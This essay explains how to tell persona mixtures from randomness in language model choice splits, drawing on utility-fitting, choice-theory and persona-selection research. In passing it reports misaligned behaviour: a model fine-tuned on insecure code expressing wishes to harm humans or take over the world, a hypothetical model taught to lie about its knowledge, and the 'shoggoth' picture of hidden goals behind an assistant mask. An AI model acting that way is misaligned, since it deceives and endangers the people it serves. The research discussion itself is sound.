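# Telling persona mixtures apart from randomness in language model choices

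## What a split between two answers can mean

A chatbot is a large language model, a program that continues text, placed inside a dialogue. It often gives different answers when asked the same question in 100 separate conversations. If the question offers two options, A and B, the model may pick A in 60 conversations and B in the other 40. These shares, 60% and 40%, are the model's choice split on the question.

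Researchers collect large numbers of splits between two answers to find out what language models prefer, value or would recommend, but a split can have more than one explanation. A single chooser may lean mildly towards A and answer noisily. Or there may be several coherent characters, some nearly always picking A and others nearly always picking B, with chance determining which one answers. Or nothing may deserve to be called a chooser until the answer has been written. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how a model produces an answer, along with some vocabulary from economics, where theorists have long studied people who choose inconsistently.

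### From context to answer

Language models read and write tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. All the text a model has before it when it produces its next token is its context. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the model itself as a conditional probability distribution: given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It does this in two steps. A neural network computes a raw score z, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

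P(token i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T)

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-support program with the context "refund order please" and four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. Their logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. When the operator sets the temperature, T, to 1, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The computer then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and selects the token whose range contains that number. It adds the token to the context and repeats the calculation.

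Temperature alone can change a split substantially. With the same four logits, the top option has a probability of 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and 0.453 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, that probability approaches 1.

A run is one sampled conversation with a model, started from a fresh context. Only the draw of each token is random, so two runs with the same model, context and numerical conditions begin with identical probabilities. They diverge at the first token where the draws differ. If the model has to reply with a single letter, they can diverge only at that letter, but if it writes some reasoning first, they may diverge much earlier. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, resampled texts from individual tokens onward and found many "forking tokens", some of them punctuation marks, at which a different draw leads to a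 very different outcome. A follow-up, *Forking Fast* (2026), used hundreds of resamples per position and reports that the probability of each final answer typically changes smoothly along the text, except for sharp changes at a few forking points.

Other causes of variation can also distort a measurement. Hydari and Iqbal list changed model versions, different retrieved documents, and how a provider batches requests, which can slightly alter the probabilities before sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across graphics processors and batch sizes and found negligible shifts for probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant ones between 0.2 and 0.8. A 60/40 split falls in that range, so its second digit is not very reliable.

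The experimenter can also create a split by averaging over prompts. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer, restricted the reply to "A" or "B", and pooled the answers over both orders of presentation. Pooling is a sensible guard against a bias towards one position, but a model that always picked the first option would show a 50/50 split even though its answer to each prompt never varied.

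### Characters in the text

A base model is trained only to predict text. Its training data include novels, screenplays, interviews and newspaper articles, so it can continue text in the voices of a vast range of characters. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to act as an assistant. This further training narrows the range of characters, but how much it does so is an empirical question.

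A persona here is a character with its own stable pattern of answers, which a model's text can express. Using the word does not imply that the character has an inner life. Shanahan and colleagues say the model "generates a distribution of characters" and refines it as the dialogue goes on, and they warn against picturing an actor who has studied one part in advance.

A split between two answers is a persona mixture if it arises because different runs express different personas. Variation that remains when the persona stays fixed is within-persona randomness. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) measured this randomness by giving GPT-5-mini 15 questions under each of 1,000 persona descriptions based on survey respondents, asking each question three times. This took 45,000 separate calls with no shared history. The description, wording and answer options stayed constant, so differences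 among the three repetitions came from calling the model again at its default temperature of 1. The experiment left out Gemini 2.5 Flash because the study had run it at temperature 0, where repeated calls should hardly vary.

One can quibble with calling the result within-persona randomness. The design holds a description fixed, and several rather different people can fit one description.

### Three models of inconsistent choice

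Economists have three standard ways to model someone who does not always make the same choice. *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice* (Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, 2002) compares them, alone and in combination, on data from people choosing between gambles.

**The independent-noise utility model.** Each option has one score u. At every choice, fresh independent noise e lands on each score, and the highest total wins:

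P(A over B) = Pr[u(A) + e(A) > u(B) + e(B)]

If the noise has the same distribution for every option, the probability depends only on the gap u(A) − u(B). Mazeika and colleagues use a version with Gaussian noise whose spread may differ between options. Each option x gets a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another common version, the Bradley–Terry model, replaces Φ with the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), applied to the plain gap in scores.

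Token sampling has exactly this form. A classical theorem, which *FlashSampling* (2026) uses to speed up text generation, states that drawing a token from the softmax probabilities is the same as adding independent Gumbel noise to every logit and taking the token with the largest total. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) interprets the logits as utilities and the temperature as the scale of the noise. A language model is therefore an independent-noise chooser for one token in one context, but that description fits any set of positive probabilities, so it can't be tested on a single case. It becomes testable only when one score per option has to account for the answers to many different questions.

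**The tremble.** The chooser has a fixed preference and occasionally slips. With probability 1 − ε it takes its best option, and with probability ε it picks at random from all n options, the best one included. In slightly different notation this is the formula in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023):

P(best option) = (1 − ε) + ε/n

With two options and a tremble of ε, the better option is chosen with probability 1 − ε/2, so a tremble of 0.10 gives a 95/5 split. A 59/41 split would require a tremble of 0.82, which is too large to call an "occasional slip". Slips are also equally common whether the options are nearly tied or far apart, whereas under independent noise a wider gap means fewer reversals.

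**The random preference model.** Here the chance element is the ranking itself. The chooser draws a whole ranking R of the options with probability π(R) and follows it without error:

P(A over B) = the sum of π(R) over all rankings R that place A above B

A model might follow the ranking A-B-C with probability 0.6 and C-B-A with probability 0.4. It would then choose A over B, B over C, and A over C 60% of the time each. The Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce these rates, because it adds the gap between A and B to the gap between B and C, which would make A beat C about 69% of the time. A single ranking A-B-C with a tremble of 0.8, meaning that 80% of choices are random, does reproduce them. So a chooser that follows one ranking very unreliably can have the same pairwise choice rates as one that switches between two opposed rankings and follows each without error.

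A persona mixture differs from randomness in how long a ranking lasts. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, distinguish two sources of random choice: a population whose members have different preferences, and one agent who chooses differently on different occasions. If the ranking is drawn afresh for every question, successive answers are independent, as they are under a tremble. If it is drawn once at the start of a run and kept, the runs resemble a population of different people, which is what a persona mixture amounts to.

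Nothing forces a researcher to pick only one of these models. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use all three ingredients at once. Their model first draws one of several sets of scores θ, and within that set it picks option i over option j with probability

α/2 + (1 − α) · σ(θ(i) − θ(j))

The choice model is Bradley–Terry with an added tremble term, α, because language models sometimes decline to choose and say they are picking at random.

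The phrase "random utility" has a narrow and a wide meaning. Chawla and colleagues use it only for scores plus independent, identically distributed noise. Echenique and Tserenjigmid let the noise terms depend on one another in any way, following *Random Utility*, a chapter of Strzalecki's (2025) monograph on stochastic choice. The random preference model is a random utility model in the wide sense, because a randomly drawn ranking is a set of utilities that vary together. So when Chawla and colleagues argue that no random utility model fits their data, they are arguing against independent noise around one set of scores. Their own mixture of orderings would count as random utility in the wide sense.

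### Two personas or one noisy chooser

Suppose a model expresses persona X in 60% of runs and persona Y in 40%. Each run contains two questions, and each question has the options A and B. Persona X picks A with probability 0.95 on each question and persona Y with probability 0.05. Within a persona the two answers are independent. (In the terms above, X prefers A, Y prefers B, and both have a tremble of 0.10.) On either question, the overall share of A is

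0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59

A single noisy chooser that picks A with probability 0.59, independently on each question, also has a 0.59 share of A. Someone who asks only one question per run can't distinguish it from a mixture of personas with the same share, however many runs they do.

The mixture and the single chooser give different results when a run includes two questions. Both answers are A in 0.6 × 0.95² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 54.3% of runs under the mixture, and in 0.59² = 34.8% under the single chooser.

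| Answers in one run | Two personas | One noisy chooser |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 54.3% | 34.8% |
| One A and one B | 9.5% | 48.4% |
| B both times | 36.3% | 16.8% |
| Correlation between the answers | 0.80 | 0 |

The correlation is the probability that both answers are A, minus what that probability would be if the answers were independent, divided by the variance of a single answer: (0.5425 − 0.3481) / (0.59 × 0.41) = 0.80. Under the mixture, a first answer of A raises the chance of a second A from 59% to 92%, and a first answer of B lowers it to 12%. Under the single chooser, the first answer doesn't change the chance of a second A.

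In a real conversation, the first answer is still in the context when the model answers the second question. This may make a consistent second answer more likely, even if there was no persona to begin with.

Even when the shares are the same, it matters which account is right if a split is to be read as strength of preference. On the single-chooser account, 59% means a mild lean towards A, a score gap of about 0.36 on the logistic scale. On the two-persona account, persona X strongly prefers A and persona Y strongly prefers B, each with a gap of about 2.9, and the 59% mostly reflects how often X appears. Utilities fitted to the pooled answers would then describe a moderate character that does not appear in any run.

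Even with one chooser, the split does not show how strong the preference is, because a small preference gap with little noise and a large gap with a lot of noise can give the same share of answers. *Time Will Tell* (2018) argues more generally that the structure of preferences cannot be inferred from noisy choices without assumptions about the structure of the noise. For human subjects, it proposes using response times as additional evidence. This is hard to apply to a model that replies with a single letter, because the network does about the same amount of computation for easy and hard questions.

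The difference also matters to users. Chawla and colleagues point out that a user gets one sampled response and never sees the aggregate. Suppose a conversation contains ten questions like the two above. If the single-chooser account is right, every user gets about six A's and four B's in no particular order. If the mixture account is right, six users in ten get a persona that typically picks A nine or ten times, and the other four get one that picks B that often.

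## The view that a model is one chooser with noisy answers

When a model chooses A over B 60% of the time, the simplest explanation is that it has one set of preferences, ranks A slightly above B, and chooses somewhat randomly when options are close. If so, a researcher can recover those preferences by asking enough times to average out the noise. The test of this view is whether scores fitted to some comparisons predict others, and it does better than one might expect.

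### One utility function for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from "You receive a kayak" to "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation", and had models compare them in pairs. In most experiments they presented each pair in both orders and ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1, which gave twenty answers per pair.

There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, too many to ask about. The researchers started with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted a mean and a variance for each outcome. They then asked about new pairs with similar fitted means and few earlier comparisons, refitted the model and repeated the process.

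The main text reports 18 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones. The appendix lists 28 open-weight models, from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. The proprietary models are GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2, so the results describe models released by the end of 2024.

Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had more orderly preferences. Larger models favoured one outcome more decisively and produced fewer cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. Choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible answer patterns are cyclic. The rate in the largest models was below 1%.

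That low rate of cycles also counts against some persona mixtures. If each comparison comes from a separate run, the earlier example model, which splits 60/40 between the rankings A-B-C and C-B-A, would produce a cycle in 24% of triples, nearly as many as coin flips would. So on most of the triples tested, either there is only one ranking or the personas share it. Shared rankings are hard to rule out, because few personas would prefer an asteroid strike to a kayak.

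To test the fitted utilities, Mazeika and colleagues held back some comparisons, rounded each one to its majority answer, and checked whether the fitted model predicted the winner. Accuracy rose steadily with scale. The results show that one ranking can predict which option usually wins. But rounding makes a 55/45 pair count the same as a 95/5 pair, so the test doesn't check whether the noise model predicts the size of the minority share, which is where the rival accounts differ.

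Other results are evidence that the utilities are not just a product of one question format. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted means correlated strongly across seven languages, different wordings and option labels, and prompts full of unrelated software logs. When asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. A linear probe, a simple predictor trained on a network's internal activations, could also estimate an outcome's utility, and its accuracy improved with scale. Changing the temperature hardly moved the fitted means (r > 0.99), but this is weak evidence because, with a one-token answer, temperature rescales the log-odds without changing which option is more likely.

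Close calls are harder to interpret. In a random sample of low-confidence pairs, GPT-4o often picked "A" regardless of which outcome had that label, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how models express indifference when the format forces a choice. In support, they show that averaging over both orders, which turns "always A" into 50/50, improves predictions of other choices in many models.

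That seems a reasonable defence of the utilities, but it is less helpful for measuring noise, because swapping the order of the options can by itself produce a 50/50 split of this kind. The fitted variance therefore combines noise between runs with a tendency to favour particular option letters.

### Reading utilities from token scores

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* builds on Daniel McFadden's conditional logit, which is the independent-noise utility model with Gumbel noise. Economists studying people have to estimate utilities from choices, but the study reads them directly from the logits of open-weight models.

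The proof that token sampling has this form is short. Give each token i the total z(i) + T·e(i), where the e's are independent Gumbel draws. If e(i) has the value e, the probability that token i beats every other token is the product, over all j ≠ i, of

exp(−exp(−[(z(i) − z(j))/T + e]))

Averaging over e and substituting t = exp(−e) gives

∫₀^∞ exp(−Kt) dt = 1/K, where K = Σⱼ exp((z(j) − z(i))/T)

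and 1/K is the softmax probability of token i.

So far this is algebra, and it holds for any model and any prompt. The economic assumption is that

z(i) = κ·V(i) + ζ

where V(i) is the utility of the option that the label stands for, κ converts utility into logits, and ζ is a shift shared by all tokens in the prompt, which cancels out when two options are compared. If V is to represent a stable preference, it has to stay the same when an option gets a different label or when the other options on the menu change.

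The study tested this on twelve models that answered without writing any reasoning first. Each prompt offered investment portfolios with expected returns between 2% and 18% and standard deviations between 10% and 55%, and asked for a single letter. For the seven open-weight models, the researchers read the logits. For the five proprietary ones, they mostly relied on repeated samples. Three of the tests have graded scores from 0 to 1:

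- **Completeness** is the probability that the answer is one of the letters on offer.
- **Reflexivity** concerns a menu in which A and B are the same portfolio. The score is 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)), so an even split scores 1 and a model that always picks the same letter scores 0.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives** concerns what happens when the menu gains a third portfolio that is worse than both of the others. If the log-odds between the original two shift by D, the score is 2/(1 + exp|D|). No shift scores 1, and a threefold change in the odds scores 0.5.

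A fourth test, transitivity, gives the share of ranked chains that the model completes without a cycle.

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Independence | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.957 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.122 | 0.968 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.994 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.986 |
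| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 0.763 | 1.000 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.857 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 0.503 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 0.301 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.802 | 0.987 |

All twelve models also scored perfectly on favouring a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both, so the economic content of the menu affects their choices.

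The reflexivity results fit the one-chooser view much less well. On that view, identical portfolios should have identical scores, so the noise should split the answers evenly. Yet nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on reflexivity, which means that, on average, one letter got more than 95% of the probability. According to the study, this has no economic cost, since the investor ends up with the same portfolio either way. The other tests present every pair in both orders and take half the difference between the two log-odds gaps, which cancels any constant bias toward a letter.

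After that correction, the simple formula V = μ − βR fits well, where μ is the expected return, R is the squared standard deviation plus the squared return, and β measures aversion to risk. For the open-weight models, it explains 89% to 98% of the variance in log-odds gaps across 680 menus. All twelve models came out risk-averse, with β from about 0.003 to 0.011.

This fit is perhaps the best evidence for a single chooser, although the study doesn't present it that way. The menus exclude pairs in which one portfolio is better on both counts, so they contain the choices on which a cautious and a bold investor could disagree. Suppose a cautious persona answered in 60% of runs and a bold one in 40%, each with hardly any noise. Wherever they disagreed, the model would choose the cautious option about 60% of the time, and the log-odds would stay near ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 however far apart the portfolios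 were. A close linear fit makes such a plateau unlikely. It doesn't rule out personas with similar attitudes to risk, or personas that differ on subjects other than investing.

The independence scores are evidence against this view. No model reached 1, and Gemma 4 scored 0.122, which is the score of a single comparison in which the odds shift by a factor of about 15. The added portfolio is worse than both of the others, so it should not change the odds between them. According to the study, a model's ordering of the options is relatively stable but the intensity of its preferences isn't. This is a serious problem for using a 60/40 split to measure preference strength, because the strength depends partly on which other options are offered.

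A training experiment shows that the method can detect a single utility function when there is one. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow the formula, with β set at 0.0001 in one version and 0.0045 in another. On menus not used in training, they recovered β values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Reflexivity rose from 0.836 to about 0.99 in both versions, so a preference for one letter isn't a fixed feature of the model.

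### How much of the variation is noise

To find out how much answers vary between runs, researchers have to repeat the same prompt and separate that variation from everything else. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, did this with word ratings. They had ten open-weight models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, covering qualities such as how exciting, moral or masculine a word is, and repeated every prompt five times at temperature 1. For each scale, they broke the ratings down as follows:

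rating = overall mean + trait + bias + idiosyncrasy + residual

Trait is the part of a word's rating that the models share. Bias is a model's tendency to rate all words high or low. Idiosyncrasy is a model's own stable deviation on a particular word. The residual is the part that changes when the same model rates the same word again.

On average, trait accounted for 32.1% of the variance and idiosyncrasy for 16.9%. Bias and residual together make up the remaining 51%, so noise between runs can account for at most about half of the variance. Idiosyncrasy's share ranged across the scales from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. This share was far too large to be an artefact of the method, because the same analysis attributed less than 0.033% of the variance to idiosyncrasy in simulated data that had none. A model's deviations on one scale were also easier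 to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 than from other models' deviations.

These results fit a single chooser with stable dispositions and considerable noise. But Kriegmair and Wulff collected each rating in a separate conversation. If a cheerful persona answered in some conversations and a gloomy one in others, the residual would combine the difference between them with ordinary noise. Separating the two would require collecting ratings of several words in each conversation and adding a term for the conversation to the statistical model.

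Questionnaire answers show a similar pattern. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires designed for people, one item per request. Three items happened to appear twice with identical prompts. Of the 150 combinations of model and item, 139 had two valid answers, and the two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of those. The correlation between first and second answers was 0.550.

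The correlation is more informative than the match rate. The repeated items come from anxiety questionnaires with four answer options, and if many models choose the option for no symptoms, exact matches will be common whether or not the answers reflect stable differences between models. Under the usual assumptions of test theory, a correlation of 0.55 means that roughly 55% of the variance in a single answer reflects stable differences between models and 45% is variation between runs. With only three items, neither figure is strong evidence.

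Averages were much steadier. Another 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires with the same answer scale. Plisiecki and colleagues averaged each model's answers to these items and found a correlation of 0.915 between the averages from the two sets of questionnaires. Independent noise would produce this pattern, since averaging 35 answers cuts its standard deviation by a factor of nearly six. But a persona drawn afresh for every request would average out in the same way, so we can't tell from this pattern which one caused the variation.

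### Mostly noise, little preference

A sceptic can conclude from the same statistical model that the score gaps are tiny, the noise is large, and the fitted utilities mostly summarise randomness. Someone who gets a single questionnaire answer from a language model has reason to take this seriously, because about three in ten of the exact repeats produced a different answer.

But the sceptical reading is too strong as a general claim. The largest models produced cycles in fewer than 1% of triples, and all twelve models reliably favoured the better portfolio, which would not happen if answers were mostly noise. The sceptical reading is more plausible for small models, which were less decisive and produced more cycles, and for options that are nearly tied.

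Some of the evidence that makes model preferences look unreliable shows sensitivity to presentation rather than noise. A model that picks "A" every time it sees two identical portfolios is consistent, but its answers depend on how the options are presented, which shouldn't matter. Repeating the question won't fix that. Swapping the labels will often help, but it can't correct for the effect of an irrelevant third option. It therefore seems better to treat sensitivity to presentation as a separate problem, which can exist whether a model contains one chooser or several.

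### Two answers in one run

If each option has a fixed score and every choice gets fresh noise, two answers in the same run should be independent, as they were for the noisy chooser in the two-question example. Departures from independence are easier to see with more questions. Suppose each run has ten questions and the model chooses A 59% of the time on each. Under independence, the number of A's per run has a mean of 5.9 and a variance of 10 × 0.59 × 0.41 = 2.4. The two-persona mixture from the previous section has the same mean but a variance of 19.9, because most runs contain either almost no A's or at least nine. A researcher could tell the two apart with a few dozen runs.

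A correlation between the answers would not by itself refute the one-chooser view. The first answer stays in the context and could change the scores for the second question, and a habit of repeating the same letter would also link the answers. A defender of the view can allow for both effects, but if the scores may change with everything said so far, the view no longer gives a definite prediction for the second answer, and the claim that the model has one stable set of preferences rules out little.

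The view also doesn't explain why some outcomes have noisier utilities than others. Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome its own variance, but their model doesn't account for the differences. Disagreement between personas is one possible reason. If an outcome has a utility of +1 in 60% of runs and −1 in the other 40%, its mean is 0.2 and its variance is 0.96. A Gaussian with those values would look like a weak preference with a lot of noise. The model also assumes that the noise on different outcomes is independent, so it can't represent a persona that raises some utilities and lowers others at the same time. Chawla and colleagues found that several orderings predict choices better than one, which suggests that this limitation matters in practice.

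Whether the model is one chooser matters most clearly for the moral comparisons that Mazeika and colleagues draw from their utilities. They fit a curve of the form U = a·ln(N) + b to the utility of N lives in each country, and calculate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. If one chooser produced the answers, that ratio describes its values, but if several personas did, the model may not accept the trade at that rate in any run.

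One set of weights can also produce very different utilities. Mazeika and colleagues gave a model the same kind of comparison after telling it which American politician it was. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at only 0.13. A defender of the one-chooser view can say that the model has its own preferences and is imitating other people's here. But that doesn't explain why the same character should answer in every run when the prompt names nobody.

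## The view that a model holds several coherent characters

A base model has no particular reason to answer as the same character every time. Its training text comes from millions of authors who disagree, and a prompt that names nobody doesn't specify which of them is speaking. If the model spreads its probability over several possible speakers, a 60/40 split in its answers may reflect how likely each speaker is.

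### Why a text predictor would keep track of authors

During training, a base model's penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the training text contains pairs of answers, and both answers in a pair come from the same author. The authors are like personas X and Y in the earlier example, who pick A with probability 0.95 and 0.05 and are mixed 60/40. Without any information about the author, the best prediction is to give A a probability of 0.59 every time, for an average penalty of 0.68 per answer. Using the first answer as a clue to the author reduces the average penalty on the second to 0.31. Because training reduces the penalty, it should favour the use of such clues wherever authors have stable opinions.

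For a predictor that does this perfectly, the probability of an answer is an average over the possible authors:

p(answer | context) = Σₖ p(persona k | context) × p(answer | persona k, context)

The first factor is the weight of persona k, and the second is how that persona would answer. A new sentence s changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

p(persona k | context, s) ∝ p(persona k | context) × p(s | persona k, context)

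The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the new weights have to add up to 1.

Suppose the question is whether to take £50 for certain (A) or gamble on winning £120 (B). Persona X is cautious and has a weight of 0.6, and persona Y is bold and has a weight of 0.4, so A starts with a probability of 0.59. Before answering, the model writes, "I keep six months' wages in a savings account." If X is five times as likely as Y to write this, the odds in favour of X rise from 1.5 to 7.5, which is a weight of 0.88. The probability of A becomes

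0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.84

If the model had instead written, "I put my last bonus on a horse," and Y were ten times as likely as X to write that, the weight of X would have fallen to 0.13 and the probability of A to 0.17.

Across many runs, the share of A would still be 59%, because the model writes these sentences itself and the rises and falls in the probability of A cancel out. Within a run, though, that probability should drift towards 0.95 or 0.05 as the text reveals more about the speaker. *Forking Fast* found mostly smooth changes, which fit this prediction, but any process in which earlier text affects the answer could produce them, even without personas.

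### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia in which each article has one invented author. A third of the authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network to predict them without author labels.

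When he sampled new articles from the network, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the authors who believe everything. So the articles contradicted one another, but most were consistent with one of the two narrower sets of beliefs. A linear probe on the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy.

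That is about as accurate as any method could be. If each token is one proposition and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an author who believes everything will draw five propositions in a row from a single set one time in sixteen, and will then look like a one-sided author. The best possible accuracy is therefore 1 − (1/3)(1/16), or 97.9%.

Andreas also set the network's starting state to the average state for articles by the first kind of author. The network then generated text like that kind of author's 89% of the time, so its internal state had a causal effect on the text and was not just correlated with it.

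The authors who believe everything pick from either set more or less at random, so even this toy example contains both a mixture of personas and randomness within a persona.

Real models are much messier, and Andreas claims less for them. He argues that they sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that these affect what comes next. His first example is a failure, in which a version of GPT-3 wrote something no coherent author would write. Continuing a sentence that said the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, it added that she always used to make it.

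His evidence from natural text includes an experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that predicted whether a review was positive with 92% accuracy. Fixing the neuron at a high or low value controlled the tone of the reviews the network generated. This shows that a network can learn to represent an author's attitude without any labels. But an attitude toward one product is much narrower than a stable character that answers hundreds of unrelated questions.

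Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect a model trained on text by authors with incompatible beliefs to have beliefs as a whole, because the beliefs belong to the individual agents it models. The same may be true of preferences.

### From simulator to Assistant

The pseudonymous writer janus gave this view much of its vocabulary in 2022. In these terms, the network is a simulator, and the characters that appear in its text are simulacra. The simulator is analogous to the laws of physics. Those laws govern a student taking an exam, but a failing grade is evidence about the student's knowledge, not about the laws. Similarly, a language model's answer is evidence about the simulacrum that the prompt brought up, and a different prompt may bring up one with the opposite preferences.

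One weakness of the comparison is that training rewards accurate predictions regardless of how the network makes them. Some shortcuts, such as a habit of answering "A", predict text well without simulating anyone.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the idea to chatbots. They published their account in February 2026 for Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and they claim no originality for it, listing Andreas and janus among their forerunners. They divide training into pre-training, which produces a base model, and post-training, which turns it into an assistant. Their main claims are these:

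1. Pre-training gives the model a distribution over personas, including many possible versions of the "Assistant" that replies to a user.
2. Post-training works like evidence about the Assistant. Each example of a good reply raises the weight of the versions that would have given it and lowers the weight of the others.
3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and context continue to affect which version of the Assistant appears in a given run.
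4. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

They don't claim that the Assistant is a single coherent persona across all contexts, that the model always stays in character, or that post-training adds no new abilities.

If post-training worked like evidence, it would narrow the distribution very unevenly. Suppose one version of the Assistant is 10% more likely than another to give each reply in the training data. After 100 independent replies, the odds in its favour would have grown by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. But if two versions would give every training reply with the same probability, training would leave their relative odds unchanged, even if one would choose the safe £50 and the other would gamble. So a persona mixture should disappear on questions that resemble the training data but could survive on other questions.

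### The evidence for persona selection

Much of the evidence that Marks and colleagues offer comes from cases where training on one narrow task changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. In an experiment by Betley and colleagues, a model trained to write insecure code also expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, answered other questions as if it were the 19th century and put the number of US states at 38. These results make sense if the training examples are evidence about who is speaking. Explicitly asking for insecure code in the training prompts prevented the broader change, presumably because writing bad code on request doesn't suggest malice.

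Some of these results are easy to fit to the theory after the fact. If the model had stayed well behaved, one could have said that most people who write insecure code are just inexperienced. The bird name result is more convincing, because hardly anyone alive today uses those names.

Marks and colleagues also point to AI assistants that describe themselves as human. For example, a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. They also cite studies of model activations suggesting that networks represent the Assistant with many of the same internal features they use for other characters.

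This evidence supports the claim that models organise behaviour into something like characters. It is much weaker evidence that a split in a model's choices comes from different characters in different runs. Most of the experiments compare a model before and after training, or under different prompts. In a persona mixture, the character must vary even when the model and the prompt stay the same.

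One example from Marks and colleagues counts against coherence within a run. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its written reasoning, began its reply by calling the equation incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to combine two traits of the Assistant, a habit of saying "No" to simple arithmetic questions and a good knowledge of arithmetic. That may be right, but a theory of coherent characters that can also explain incoherent answers needs an independent way to identify which traits are producing an answer.

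### How much the Assistant explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a system's behaviour comes from its persona, and describe a range of possibilities. In the "shoggoth" view, at one extreme, the network has goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. The view is named after an alien creature. In the "operating system" view, at the other extreme, the network is a neutral engine and only the characters running on it have goals. In the intermediate "router" view, post-training may create a simple mechanism that switches between personas according to the situation. Another character could also be playing the Assistant, or the network could be continuing a story in which a helpful Assistant eventually goes bad.

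A split in a model's choices is hardest to interpret under the router view. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas, Alice and Bob. Alice knows about events up to 2025, while Bob's knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to make Alice lie or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If models do switch, the persona depends on the question, and two answers in the same run could come from different characters.

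A coin-flip experiment suggests that personas, at least in their simplest form, don't fully explain a model's choices. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers two tasks, one the model tends to favour and one it tends to avoid, and flips a coin to choose between them. The message stops just before the result. In one case the model gave 88% of the probability to "heads", which led to the favoured task, and 1% to "tails". The same tendency appeared across 50 versions of the message, while the base model typically gave each side about 50%.

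The model is predicting the user's words here, so the Assistant's preferences have affected text that the Assistant isn't writing. On the shoggoth view, the network itself may have acquired the preferences. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes. The result is consistent with both views, but it is hard to explain if the model only predicts text and has simply updated its beliefs about who the Assistant is.

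In a shorter summary, *The persona selection model*, Anthropic says it is confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that they explain everything or that the account will hold as post-training grows.

### Choice splits before and after post-training

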